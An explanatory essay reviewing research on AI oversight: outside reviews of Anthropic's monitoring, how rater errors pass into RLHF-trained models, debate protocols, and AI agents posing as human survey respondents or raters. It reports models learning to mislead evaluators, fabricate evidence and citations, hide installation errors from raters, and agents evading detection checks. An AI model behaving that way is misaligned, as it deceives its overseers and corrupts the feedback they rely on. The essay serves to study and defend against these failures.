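Developers already use their own models as checkers, as Anthropic did in its search for cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of its Claude models, includes Claude's own review of the assessment. This is a sensible extra check. If Claude points out a gap in the argument, a person can verify it. Claude's approval is much weaker evidence that the assessment is right, because a model with hidden aims would also approve of a report that called it safe.

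### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

One remedy is to bring in people from outside. The August 2026 *Risk Report* argued that catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was unlikely, partly because Anthropic would probably catch or block harmful behaviour. An appendix describes how the company monitors the work its models do internally. Some of the report's text and evidence appear only in an internal version.

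Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

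Someone who had read only the public version, however carefully, would therefore have overrated the monitoring. After METR's review, she knows her estimate was too high, but not by how much. She can't examine the examples to judge whether they show a few odd lapses or a general weakness, so she has to trust METR's reading of them.

She also has to trust Anthropic, because METR did. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on the internal report and describe it as relatively lightweight. They could confirm only that Anthropic's conclusions followed from the evidence it had chosen to give them, and they had no independent way to find an embarrassing incident if the report left one out. Anthropic may well have left out nothing important, and it did give them examples that made it look worse.

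Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers report that they changed no conclusions in response to its comments. Such rights still affect how readers should treat outside reviews. If a company blocked three of five critical reviews and none of five favourable ones, the public would see five favourable reviews out of seven. Anthropic allowed a review this critical to be published, which is some evidence that it does not use its veto this way.

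METR obtained much more access for its next two publications, in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it did so to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers.

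METR's greater access did not give readers more evidence. In November the public relied less on Anthropic's choice of evidence and more on METR's judgement of it. That is probably an improvement, since METR has less to gain from a flattering verdict, although it does need companies to keep inviting it in. The new terms also allowed METR to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

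Readers can't fill the gaps left by the hidden evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. METR's and Anthropic's researchers were themselves unsure how to interpret it, and other experts might read it differently. A company that can't publish such evidence could show it to a second outside reviewer who works separately from the first. Readers still wouldn't see the evidence, but they would learn whether the two reviewers agreed.

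## How evaluators' errors pass into trained models

If an evaluator approves a bad answer and her rating helps to train a model, thousands of better ratings may outweigh her mistake, or the model may repeat it in millions of answers. The outcome depends mostly on whether other raters make the same mistake.

### Which errors average out

Suppose careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, but one rating in five is a slip that records the opposite choice. The recorded preference for A falls to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and by the usual reward-model formula, A's lead shrinks from 1.39 points to 0.75. Slips like these don't change the ranking, but they narrow the gap between the scores, so the developer needs more comparisons to detect it.

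Suppose that raters can't check citations, and that they prefer a cited answer to an equally good uncited one 70% of the time, whether or not the cited work exists. The reward model learns to add 0.85 points, the natural logarithm of 70/30, for a citation, real or fabricated. Hiring more raters of the same kind only makes that estimate more precise.

Training then amplifies the preference. With the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the ideal result of RLHF multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. Suppose the original model invents a source 5% of the time when it has no real one to cite, and evaluators prefer the answer with the invented source 70% of the time. After training, the model would invent a source 78% of the time with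 β at 0.2, and 99.6% of the time with β at 0.1. Real training stops short of this ideal, and other features of an answer also affect its score, but a 70% preference can still lead a model to invent sources in nearly all such cases.

A few diligent raters can greatly reduce the problem but not eliminate it. If a fifth of raters check every citation and always reject an answer that contains a fabricated citation, that answer still wins 56% of comparisons. With β at 0.2, the fabrication rate then rises to 15% instead of 78%. It would fall only if more than about 29% of raters checked. These figures assume that checking exposes the fabrication. If a search leads to a forged page that matches the citation, the diligent raters will approve the fabrication too.

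### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real people. They trained small language models to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for their answers, and to write programs that solve given problems. People then judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged the passage questions had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests.

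The researchers used two reward models for the passage questions. One was a general model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models, and the other was a task-specific model trained on people's ratings of similar arguments. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available, because evaluators in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests.

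| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after RLHF than before in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They used their full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540), so carelessness doesn't explain their errors.

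The model became more persuasive after RLHF partly because it got better at fabricating evidence. The original model also invented evidence, but its inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one answer about academic publishing, the RLHF-trained model invented economic statistics, and the evaluator agreed with the answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The model's programs also became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, the RLHF-trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and fooled the evaluator, while the original model's program passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

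Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the problem probably comes from flaws in the reward rather than from RLHF itself. The general reward model helped to mislead people who had played no part in training it. Different people apparently share enough weaknesses that a model trained on one group's judgments can mislead another group.

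This is good evidence for the fourth premise, that evaluators' errors don't cancel out. It is weaker evidence about a degraded information environment, because the evaluators had genuine passages on screen and lacked only time. The models were also small by today's standards, with about seven billion parameters each.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe the problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Let s be everything that happened while a system did its work, and let G(s) be the true value of s to the rater. The rater sees only an observation o, such as a log file, and uses it to form a belief B(s|o), the probability she gives to each possible s. She rates the work by its expected value under that belief, Σ B(s|o)G(s), and a standard reward model learns this apparent value instead of the true one.

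For any way the system might behave, let J be its average true value and J_obs its average apparent value. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates the work, and E⁻ the average amount by which she underestimates it. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

If training finds a behaviour that looks best to the rater but isn't the best, that behaviour has a higher apparent value (J_obs) and a lower true value (J) than the best one. The rater must therefore overestimate it more (higher E⁺) or underestimate it less (lower E⁻). Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification, in which the system gives up real value to make its good work visible. Their main theorem is that at least one of the two must occur in this situation, provided that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

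Their leading example is an agent that installs software and can add a command that hides error messages. To use invented values, suppose a successful installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error −5, a hidden failure −6 because the user must later hunt for the cause, and not trying 0. Suppose also that attempts succeed half the time.

- An agent that shows its errors earns 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and the rater sees exactly that.
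- An agent that hides them earns 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2.0. But a rater who sees an empty log thinks there is only a 20% chance of a hidden failure and otherwise assumes the agent never tried. She values the log at −1.2, so the agent appears to earn 4.4.

Training therefore favours hiding errors. To reverse this, the rater would have to be more than 83% sure that an empty log means a hidden failure. Her 20% estimate may have been accurate before training, when the agent rarely hid anything, but she didn't update it as training changed what an empty log meant. Lang and colleagues note that a perfect reasoner who always knew how the current system behaves would avoid the problem.

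Suspicious raters cause the opposite problem. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and a rater who takes the missing message as a sign of laziness trains the agent to print long logs that nobody wants. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done and leaves no time to plan the next week's. A degraded information environment could lead credulous raters to reward fabricated support and suspicious raters to reward elaborate displays of legitimacy.

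### Correcting for what raters believed

If a developer knows what raters believed, it can partly undo the damage. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where standard RLHF had learned the wrong behaviour. Taking the rater's beliefs into account gave the right behaviour in three, one of them by luck. It failed in the fourth because ratings can be compatible with several different sets of values even when the rater's beliefs are known. If two outcomes always look the same to raters, the developer can learn only an average of what the two are worth, however many ratings it collects.

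*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) makes the approach more realistic by describing work in terms of its features, since people don't hold probabilities over every possible sequence of events. Each feature has a true strength λ in a piece of work, a strength ε that the rater believes it has, and a value R to her. The true value of the work is the sum of λ × R over all features, but her rating is the sum of ε × R.

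In an old experiment, for example, evaluators watching video of a simulated robot hand praised it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A developer who knows the evaluators thought they saw a grasp can attribute their praise to grasping and from then on reward only real grasps. Similarly, if a rater awards an answer 2 points because she believes its source is real, the developer could assign those points to "has a real source", so that an answer with a forged source gets none of them.

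Lang and Forré prove that ratings determine the true values of all work if raters' beliefs are varied enough. Specifically, every combination of features that can occur must be a weighted sum of combinations that raters believe in at some point. Suppose raters think that every cited answer has both a real source and a correct claim, and that uncited answers have neither. Their ratings then reveal only the combined value of the two features. Showing raters some answers that they know have a real source but a false claim would separate the two values.

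Lang and Forré's work is theoretical, and they suggest that large AI models might supply a usable account of raters' beliefs. Forged evidence adds a further difficulty, because the developer must discover that a source is forged before it can withhold the points. The method suits cases where a slow check can later establish what a hurried rater missed, and helps much less where nobody can tell.

### Do models learn to fabricate citations?

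*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) is the study that comes closest to testing whether models learn from evidence that their judges can't verify. In the suspected reward hacking, a model earns credit for looking well sourced when it isn't. Naboulsi registered the predictions and analyses before querying any model.

The study used 900 questions on US federal case law, scientific papers and medicine. A third asked about well-known works and a third about obscure but real ones. The rest had no correct citation, so any source given in an answer would be invented. Naboulsi put the questions to 12 published versions of three open models. For each model, these ranged from the base model, which has only learned to predict text, through the stages of post-training that turn it into an assistant. Each version answered every question under four prompts, which gave 43,200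 answers.

Requests for citations made the clearest difference. Among post-trained models, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 34% under a neutral prompt to 74% when the prompt asked for sources. Among base models, it fell from 9% to under 1%. Asking only for a longer answer produced 28 points less fabrication than asking for citations, so length was not the main reason for the increase.

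When Naboulsi added three more models, the rise in post-trained models persisted (35% to 75%), but the fall in base models nearly disappeared. The new base model, Qwen2.5-72B, rose from 48% to 72%, much as the post-trained models did. The original base models' figures are also low in large part because those models seldom cited anything.

Other results fit the reward-hacking explanation less well. Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most on obscure but real works, where the incentive to invent a source is strongest. Fabrication on those questions rose from about 5% to 57%, but it rose on the others too, and the predicted difference didn't appear. With 12 models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With 15 models, the chance was 83%, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

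After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, the odds of fabrication were ten times higher than in base models. They were 17 times higher after the next stage, which trains on preferences, and stayed there. Most of the increase therefore came before any preference training. The example answers may themselves have contained unchecked citations, so failures of checking could still be the cause, but the study can't show that.

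Naboulsi also built a simple automatic evaluator that used only surface features of citations, such as their number and format. It favoured post-trained answers over base ones 86% of the time, but only 52% of the time when both had the same number of citations. A reward that counts sources without checking them would encourage models to cite more sources, but these results don't show whether the developers of these models used such a reward.

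Naboulsi's conclusion is "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models are better at following instructions, and a model that obeys a request for sources without having any will invent some, even if no rater rewarded it for doing so. Settling the matter would require training the same model twice, once with a judge that checks citations and once with one that doesn't.

### A judge that lost its footing

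Naboulsi classified 40,840 citations using databases and, where they found no match, an AI judge that could search the web. In a first check of 50 citations, this process agreed with Naboulsi's own labels 96% of the time, but calling every citation real would have scored 88%. On a harder sample of 150, its weighted accuracy was 72%, compared with 55% for calling every citation real. The process caught 78% of the fabrications in that sample, and 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated. Naboulsi labelled both samples alone, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have disagreed.

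The judge's behavior also changed during the work. Partway through, the share of citations it accepted or rejected without reporting any effort to verify them rose from under 2% to 13%, and the share it called fabricated rose from 37% to 49%. Its reported effort later recovered, but it still called 50% of citations fabricated. The mix of citations had barely changed, and the judge called fewer citations real even for questions about well-known works. It seems to have become stricter, for reasons Naboulsi could not establish.

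The shift in the judge's grading matters less for comparisons between models than for the absolute rates. Naboulsi found no sign that it affected the training stages differently, though one of the tests on prompts did find a difference, mainly for the prompt that allowed models to admit uncertainty. The problem would be more serious for a company that used a judge like this one in training, because the reward for the same answer would change midway and the model would learn from both versions. The judge had difficulty partly because publishers' websites refused some of its requests and it couldn't use the main case-law database.

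### Worse raters, worse models, worse raters

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that such errors can compound, and that "the human rater can become the exploitable part of the reward channel". People who supervise AI agents for long periods get tired, lose practice and approve plans they have barely read. If developers treat those approvals as signs of success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which further weaken the next round of supervision.

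The argument is plausible, and parts of it have support. Wen and colleagues showed that training on a flawed reward can make a model's answers harder to judge. They did not test the whole loop, which would require training another model on the worse judgements. The loop also depends on developers using approvals without auditing them, and developers can choose to audit.

One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, while the user of an agent has to authorise a long series of actions as they unfold. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that adaptation will fail. One remedy Mitchell and colleagues propose is planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor notices. A developer could also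 discard approvals from supervisors who miss too many of these errors, before those approvals reach a reward model.

### Debate with authenticated quotations

The main response to evaluators' errors is to give the judge better help. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Each has a reason to expose the other's errors, so the judge may only need to decide which one has been shown to be wrong.

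Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested it with questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. A debate ran as follows:

1. Each debater received one of two possible answers to defend, one right and one wrong.
2. Both wrote an argument of up to 150 words at the same time, without seeing each other's.
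3. They did this for three rounds, and from the second round on they could answer what the other had said.
4. Whenever a debater quoted the story, a program compared the quotation with the text and marked it as verified only if it matched exactly.
5. The judge read the debate, having been told to trust only verified quotations, and chose an answer.

Human judges were right 88% of the time when judging debates, 78% when a single AI adviser was assigned to defend the right answer half the time, and 60% with no help. For AI judges the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. When Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the other side. A more persuasive lone adviser made AI judges less accurate.

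These results are impressive, but the evidence was authenticated before the judge saw it. A dishonest debater could quote selectively or misinterpret a passage, but could not get the judge to trust an invented one. The story was also the final authority on every question, so nobody could claim it was forged. An evaluator judging an AI's account of a border clash has neither authenticated evidence nor a final authority to check the account against.

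### Judges who don't check

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied tasks where the judge can see all the evidence but may not understand it. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a second model (the critic) said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Hearing the critic as well as the proposer improved the judge's accuracy in three of five combinations of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic made no measurable difference.

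Where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 points, and rejected right ones about as often as before. This improvement matters most for a reward model because approving a wrong solution teaches the trained model to produce more like it, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. A single critique produced nearly all of the improvement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

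In both failures, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge stopped checking once it received the criticism, which it treated as testimony to be summarised. With only five combinations, Elasky and colleagues can't say which mattered more. Either would be a problem where sources may be forged, because a judge who can't check a critic's claim that a document is fake has little choice but to treat it as testimony.

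People have a related weakness, which Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people difficult two-choice questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, and let them question an AI that they knew to be right most of the time. Participants were right 71% of the time and the AI alone 75%, so they would have done better by accepting its answers. Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. The arguments did not clearly improve accuracy overall, but they did improve it on the questions where the AI was wrong.

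In a second study, 106 freelancers spent up to about 20 minutes per question researching an AI's answers online. Some also received a list of suggested questions to look into, but it didn't help. They scored 73%, against 74% for those without the list. In both groups, research made people more confident in the AI's answers even when they were wrong. This happened without anyone planting false pages, so an evaluator who searches for confirmation in a web full of fabrications should find it even more easily.

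### How many checks are enough?

Even a judge who checks an AI's claims will sometimes make mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyzes what such a judge can still guarantee. In its protocol, a person tests a claim through a series of small checks, rejects it at the first failure, and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

Suppose that each check, done properly, exposes a false claim at least half the time, and that the reviewer botches one check in 20. In the worst case, a botched check always passes a false claim and always fails a true one. A false claim then passes all five of five checks at most 4% of the time, but a true one passes them all only 77% of the time. With ten checks, those figures fall to 0.2% and 60%. A regulator who adds checks out of suspicion will therefore catch more false complaints but also dismiss more of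 the genuine ones.

These guarantees hold whatever the AI says, but only if each check has the assumed chance of exposing a false claim. Zhang and colleagues leave it to the protocol's users to ensure this. In their example, a conference organiser checks randomly chosen requirements of a schedule against fixed records of speakers and rooms. If someone has altered the records to match the schedule, every check passes, however many the organiser runs. The paper's simulations used AI models in place of human reviewers, so how often people make mistakes in such checks remains to be measured.

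### True statements, chosen for effect

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* how a debater can mislead a judge about a side issue even if every statement in the debate is accurate and she reaches the right verdict. For example, a regulator might ask whether a delivery robot's brakes meet the legal standard. If they do, the winning debater could prove it with many different sets of genuine tests. By choosing only tests in which a rival's robot did badly, it could also leave her with a poor opinion of the rival, which nobody had asked about or disputed.

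Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for a formal debate in which one side reports a long series of probabilities and the other may challenge any of them. The judge has to tolerate small inaccuracies, and a debater can lean consistently in one direction within that tolerance. Each lean reveals almost nothing, but the leans add up over the series. Similarly, one toss barely helps distinguish a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from one that lands heads 49% of the time, but 10,000 tosses identify the right coin about 98% of the time.

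Their remedy is to have the opponent look for persistent leaning across many rounds. This limits the effect but doesn't remove it, and it gives the judge more work. They haven't tested how far such leaning would sway a human judge. Still, the result shows a limit of authentication, because proving that every document is genuine would not reveal which genuine documents a debater left out.

### Debating a source that may be forged

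Suppose two AI systems debate whether a delivery robot injured someone, and one of them presents a video. If the video is forged, an honest opponent can look for an earlier copy, a shadow that falls the wrong way for the time of day, or a log showing that the robot was charging at the time. If the video is genuine, an honest defender can look for footage from a second camera or a hospital record. The strongest argument for debate with doubtful sources is that it gives a debater a reason to search for the one detail that a hurried evaluator could check herself.

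But the detail must lead to something she already has reason to trust. Otherwise each side can present its own video and call the other's fake. A judge as skilled as the people who viewed the silent clips in *Synthetic Realities* would then pick the genuine video about 65% of the time, far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues' judges achieved with verified quotations. With a 150-word limit, answering a false accusation of forgery could also use up a whole round.

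A forgery that deceives both debaters is worse, because neither will challenge it. Khan and colleagues' debaters had both read the true story, so the one with the right answer always had real evidence to cite. Two systems that rely on the same fabricated article will argue only about what it implies. The judge would then hear no one question whether the article is true, which is the challenge she most needs. To catch the forgery, at least one debater needs records that the forger could not reach, such as the robot's own logs.

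## Human feedback that does not come from humans

A developer who buys ratings usually sees account names and answers, and has to trust that the answers came from people. A rater pool is contaminated when AI systems supply or shape some of its answers and the buyer counts those answers as independent human judgements.

AI help is not harmful in itself. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes the data behind a family of reward models, reports that people with AI tools labelled comparisons better than people without them, particularly on objective tasks. Buyers can allow for the help if they know about it. Otherwise, they may count a single model's opinion many times, as if many people had reached it independently.

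### From polishing to delegation

*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuum from partial AI help to an AI agent that does everything. For feedback data, partial help needs to be split into help that affects the wording and help that affects the choice, because the difference matters a great deal.

A rater who decides that answer B is better and then asks a chatbot to tidy her explanation has still made the choice herself, so data on raters' choices is unharmed. But the written explanations become more uniform, and a polished explanation may no longer say quite what she meant.

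If an annotator lets a chatbot choose, the dataset records the chatbot's preference under her name. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators in which AI suggestions didn't make people faster but did make them more confident. People adopted the suggestions often enough to change the distribution of labels.

Suppose 60% of raters would prefer answer A to answer B, but the chatbot always prefers B. If 30% of raters submit the chatbot's choice instead of their own, only 42% of the recorded choices favour A, and the reward model learns the wrong ranking. If the chatbot always prefers A, 72% of the recorded choices favour A. Two randomly chosen raters then agree 60% of the time, compared with 52% without copying, so a buyer who treats agreement as a sign of quality would think the data had improved.

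An agent that completes the whole task causes the same distortion and also adds people who don't exist to the dataset. Its operator can give it an age, a job and a home state, and its answers are then recorded as those of, say, a retired farmer. One operator can also run many accounts.

Even ratings that come only from humans are an imperfect standard, because people sometimes answer without having a real preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

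### What Westwood's agent could do

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that answers surveys in character and remembers its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which survey researchers use to catch careless people and simple bots. Westwood put the cost at about $0.05 per survey, compared with the $1.50 a respondent is typically paid.

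The agent also followed instructions to favour one side. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls had about 1,600 respondents on average.

The agent could distort results without any such instruction. In a replication of an experiment on support for military strikes, it guessed the researchers' hypothesis 85% of the time. Its support for a strike was about 34 points lower when the target was a democracy, while support in a human sample was about 10 points lower. A developer testing whether a new model seems more helpful than the old one could similarly get answers that match the result it hopes for.

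These results show that an agent can produce plausible answers, but not that it can earn money on a survey platform for months. To save time, Westwood took most of the answers straight from the model rather than through a live survey page. He doesn't claim that agents dominate survey panels, and thinks their number may be impossible to measure.

### How many respondents are agents?

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first tried 12 tests for detecting AI agents on 211 people who took a survey in person. They kept the five tests that people rarely failed but ordinary commercial agents often failed, then gave the survey to between 76 and 205 respondents on each of seven platforms.

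| Source of respondents | Failed the best single test | Failed any of the five |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) | 37.0% | 41.0% |

The failure rates do not directly measure AI use. If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people, about two in five of the flagged Prolific respondents are people. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group could also be due to chance. MTurk's 41% failure rate is far too high to be explained by false flags or chance, although some of those respondents may have been people pasting in answers from elsewhere.

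*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) found much less. Among 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms, it detected agents in 11–16% of MTurk responses and at most 1% elsewhere. Even the detected responses looked more like the work of older scripted bots than of AI agents. Differences between types of platform in the quality of human answers were several times larger than the effect of agents or AI help.

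According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Prolific funded that study and built its detector, which outside researchers can't examine. Westwood objected on both grounds. In a trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by five kinds of agent and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. The trial doesn't show how the detector would handle other kinds of agent. The study also used participants with high approval ratings, so a buyer who accepts anyone might see more contamination.

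The two studies agree that MTurk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, is much worse than the other platforms. Much of the remaining gap between their results is probably because they counted different things. Gordon and colleagues looked for software taking the survey, while Zhang, Walatka and colleagues flagged anyone who failed one of five tests, which a person who gets answers from a chatbot can also fail.

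Such people are common. Westwood cites a 2024 study in which 34% of a Prolific sample admitted using AI for open-ended questions. Rilla, Werner and colleagues cite another in which up to 24% of crowdworkers used it after being asked not to. Neither figure separates people who used AI to polish their own answers from those who let it choose the answers, the distinction that matters most for ratings.

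### Why capable agents may still be rare

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that Westwood conflated people who use AI for help, agents that complete a survey they are given, and agents that remain undetected in a managed panel. They say he demonstrated the second, but his alarm depends on the third. An agent on a well-run platform needs an account with a credible history, and the platform can compare its devices and behaviour across many surveys.

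They have an interest in the outcome, since one works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their letter, but the distinction is still sound. Their complaint that Westwood withheld his code is too broad. He published the code that generates the answers and withheld only the scripts that submit them, though those scripts are what matter for their objection.

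Cost is another obstacle to passing off AI agents as human survey respondents. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues gave an expert full knowledge of their tests and let the expert refine an agent against them. The agent was never caught, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. The tests caught all six purpose-built agents whose designers didn't know the tests.

Agents good enough to go unnoticed may still be common. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues think this unlikely because their undetected agent would have cost more to run than it earned. Their argument depends on that cost, and a small operator may find a cheaper way.

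Contamination can arrive suddenly where nobody checks accounts. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey advertised through professional and social networks in September 2025. It received 32 responses in three weeks, then jumped to 2,334 in the fourth. The researchers suspected that AI had written most of these. Public complaint forms and police tip pages are similarly open.

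A small share of agents matters more when the result is close. A coordinated 1% of respondents could reverse a very close poll, but would only lower a 60% preference for answer A to 59.4%. Agents can also supply a larger share of ratings than of accounts, because a rating job may let each account do unlimited tasks, whereas a survey usually takes one response per account. If agents make up 1% of accounts and each does 20 times as much work as a person, they supply about 17% of the ratings.

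### Nine agents and 3,242 people

Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, tested whether the cost of running AI agents still protects surveys from them. They ran nine agent configurations 40 times each on a survey about AI that 3,242 people on Prolific had already taken. Three configurations used only freely available software on the researchers' own computer, so each run cost nothing but electricity. The others cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey. Human participants had received £0.75 each, so only the most expensive configuration would clearly have cost more in usage fees than it earned.

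Every agent configuration failed at least one check, but no single check caught them all. Free and commercial agents tended to fail different checks. Open-text answers distinguished agents from people best. The free agents' text was the least like human text, although their response times were closer to people's than the commercial agents' were.

Cheap agents therefore exist, and one agent has passed a strong set of tests, but neither study produced a cheap agent that passed such tests. The nine agents ran in January and February 2026 on models that are now old, and Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues didn't tune the agents to avoid detection, so the results probably understate what is possible today.

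The finding about open text poses a problem for human feedback, which is often just a click on the better of two answers. A buyer could ask raters to explain some of their choices, but might then mistake an honest rater who polishes her explanation for an AI agent.

When AI agents are rare among study participants, even a good test can flag more people than agents. *A Framework for Detecting AI Agents in Online Research* describes questions that are easy for people and hard for AI models. These questions caught 97.1% of 526 agents, compared with 2.3% for ordinary attention checks. They also wrongly flagged 4.1% of 1,007 people. At those rates, only 19% of flagged participants would be agents if agents made up 1% of the pool, rising to 94% if they made up 40%.

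Crowdworkers falsely accused of using AI can lose their pay. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Of the 44 who had noticed AI use, 17 rejected submissions and 7 withheld payment. The most common signs they relied on were unusually fast completion and an AI-like style, which is a subjective judgment.

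### The raters who train AI

Some of the people in these pools do train and test AI. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 58% of the experienced researchers had used crowdworkers to evaluate model outputs and 38% had used them to train models, mostly through Prolific or MTurk, so the prevalence figures apply fairly directly to the data those researchers collected.

Large AI companies also buy feedback from specialist firms. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* distinguishes general marketplaces such as MTurk from dedicated data-labelling platforms such as Surge AI and Scale AI. Nieman Lab reported that journalists, some with over a decade of experience, worked for Scale AI's platform Outlier, which pays by the hour for tasks such as grading the accuracy of AI answers.

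Public figures on AI use among these vetted raters are hard to find. The firms may well measure it, but outside overseers have no obvious equivalent of the survey audits to consult. The survey figures are not a reliable guide, because AI use among these raters could be higher or lower. Hourly pay gives a rater less reason to rush than a fixed fee does, and a firm that employs someone for months can compare their work over time. But grading a long technical answer is much harder than ticking boxes about one's opinions, so the temptation to ask a chatbot is greater.

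An auditor could start by asking a firm how many raters it has checked, by what method, and how often that method wrongly flags people. Without that error rate, the auditor couldn't interpret the other answers.

### Scoring what a worker adds

Clicks contain no writing style to analyse, but they do contain patterns of agreement. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, use these to score each worker by the information her answers carry beyond what a language model would have supplied. For a choice between answers A and B, the method works roughly as follows:

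1. The buyer has a language model answer the same questions, or a sample of them.
2. The buyer sorts the questions by the model's answer, so that one group contains all the comparisons in which the model preferred A.
3. Within a group, the buyer picks a question that both the worker and a randomly chosen colleague answered. The worker gains a point if they gave the same answer.
4. The buyer compares the worker's answer to that question with the colleague's answer to a different question in the group. The worker loses a point if these match.
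5. The worker's score is the average over many such pairs, with each group weighted by its share of the questions.

Suppose that, when the model prefers A, careful workers choose A 70% of the time, and two of them agree on the same question 80% of the time. Their answers to different questions would match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A careful worker's score is the difference, 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. A worker who copies the model always answers A in this group, so she matches a careful colleague 70% of the time whether or not they are looking at the same question, and her score is zero. A worker who guesses also scores zero.

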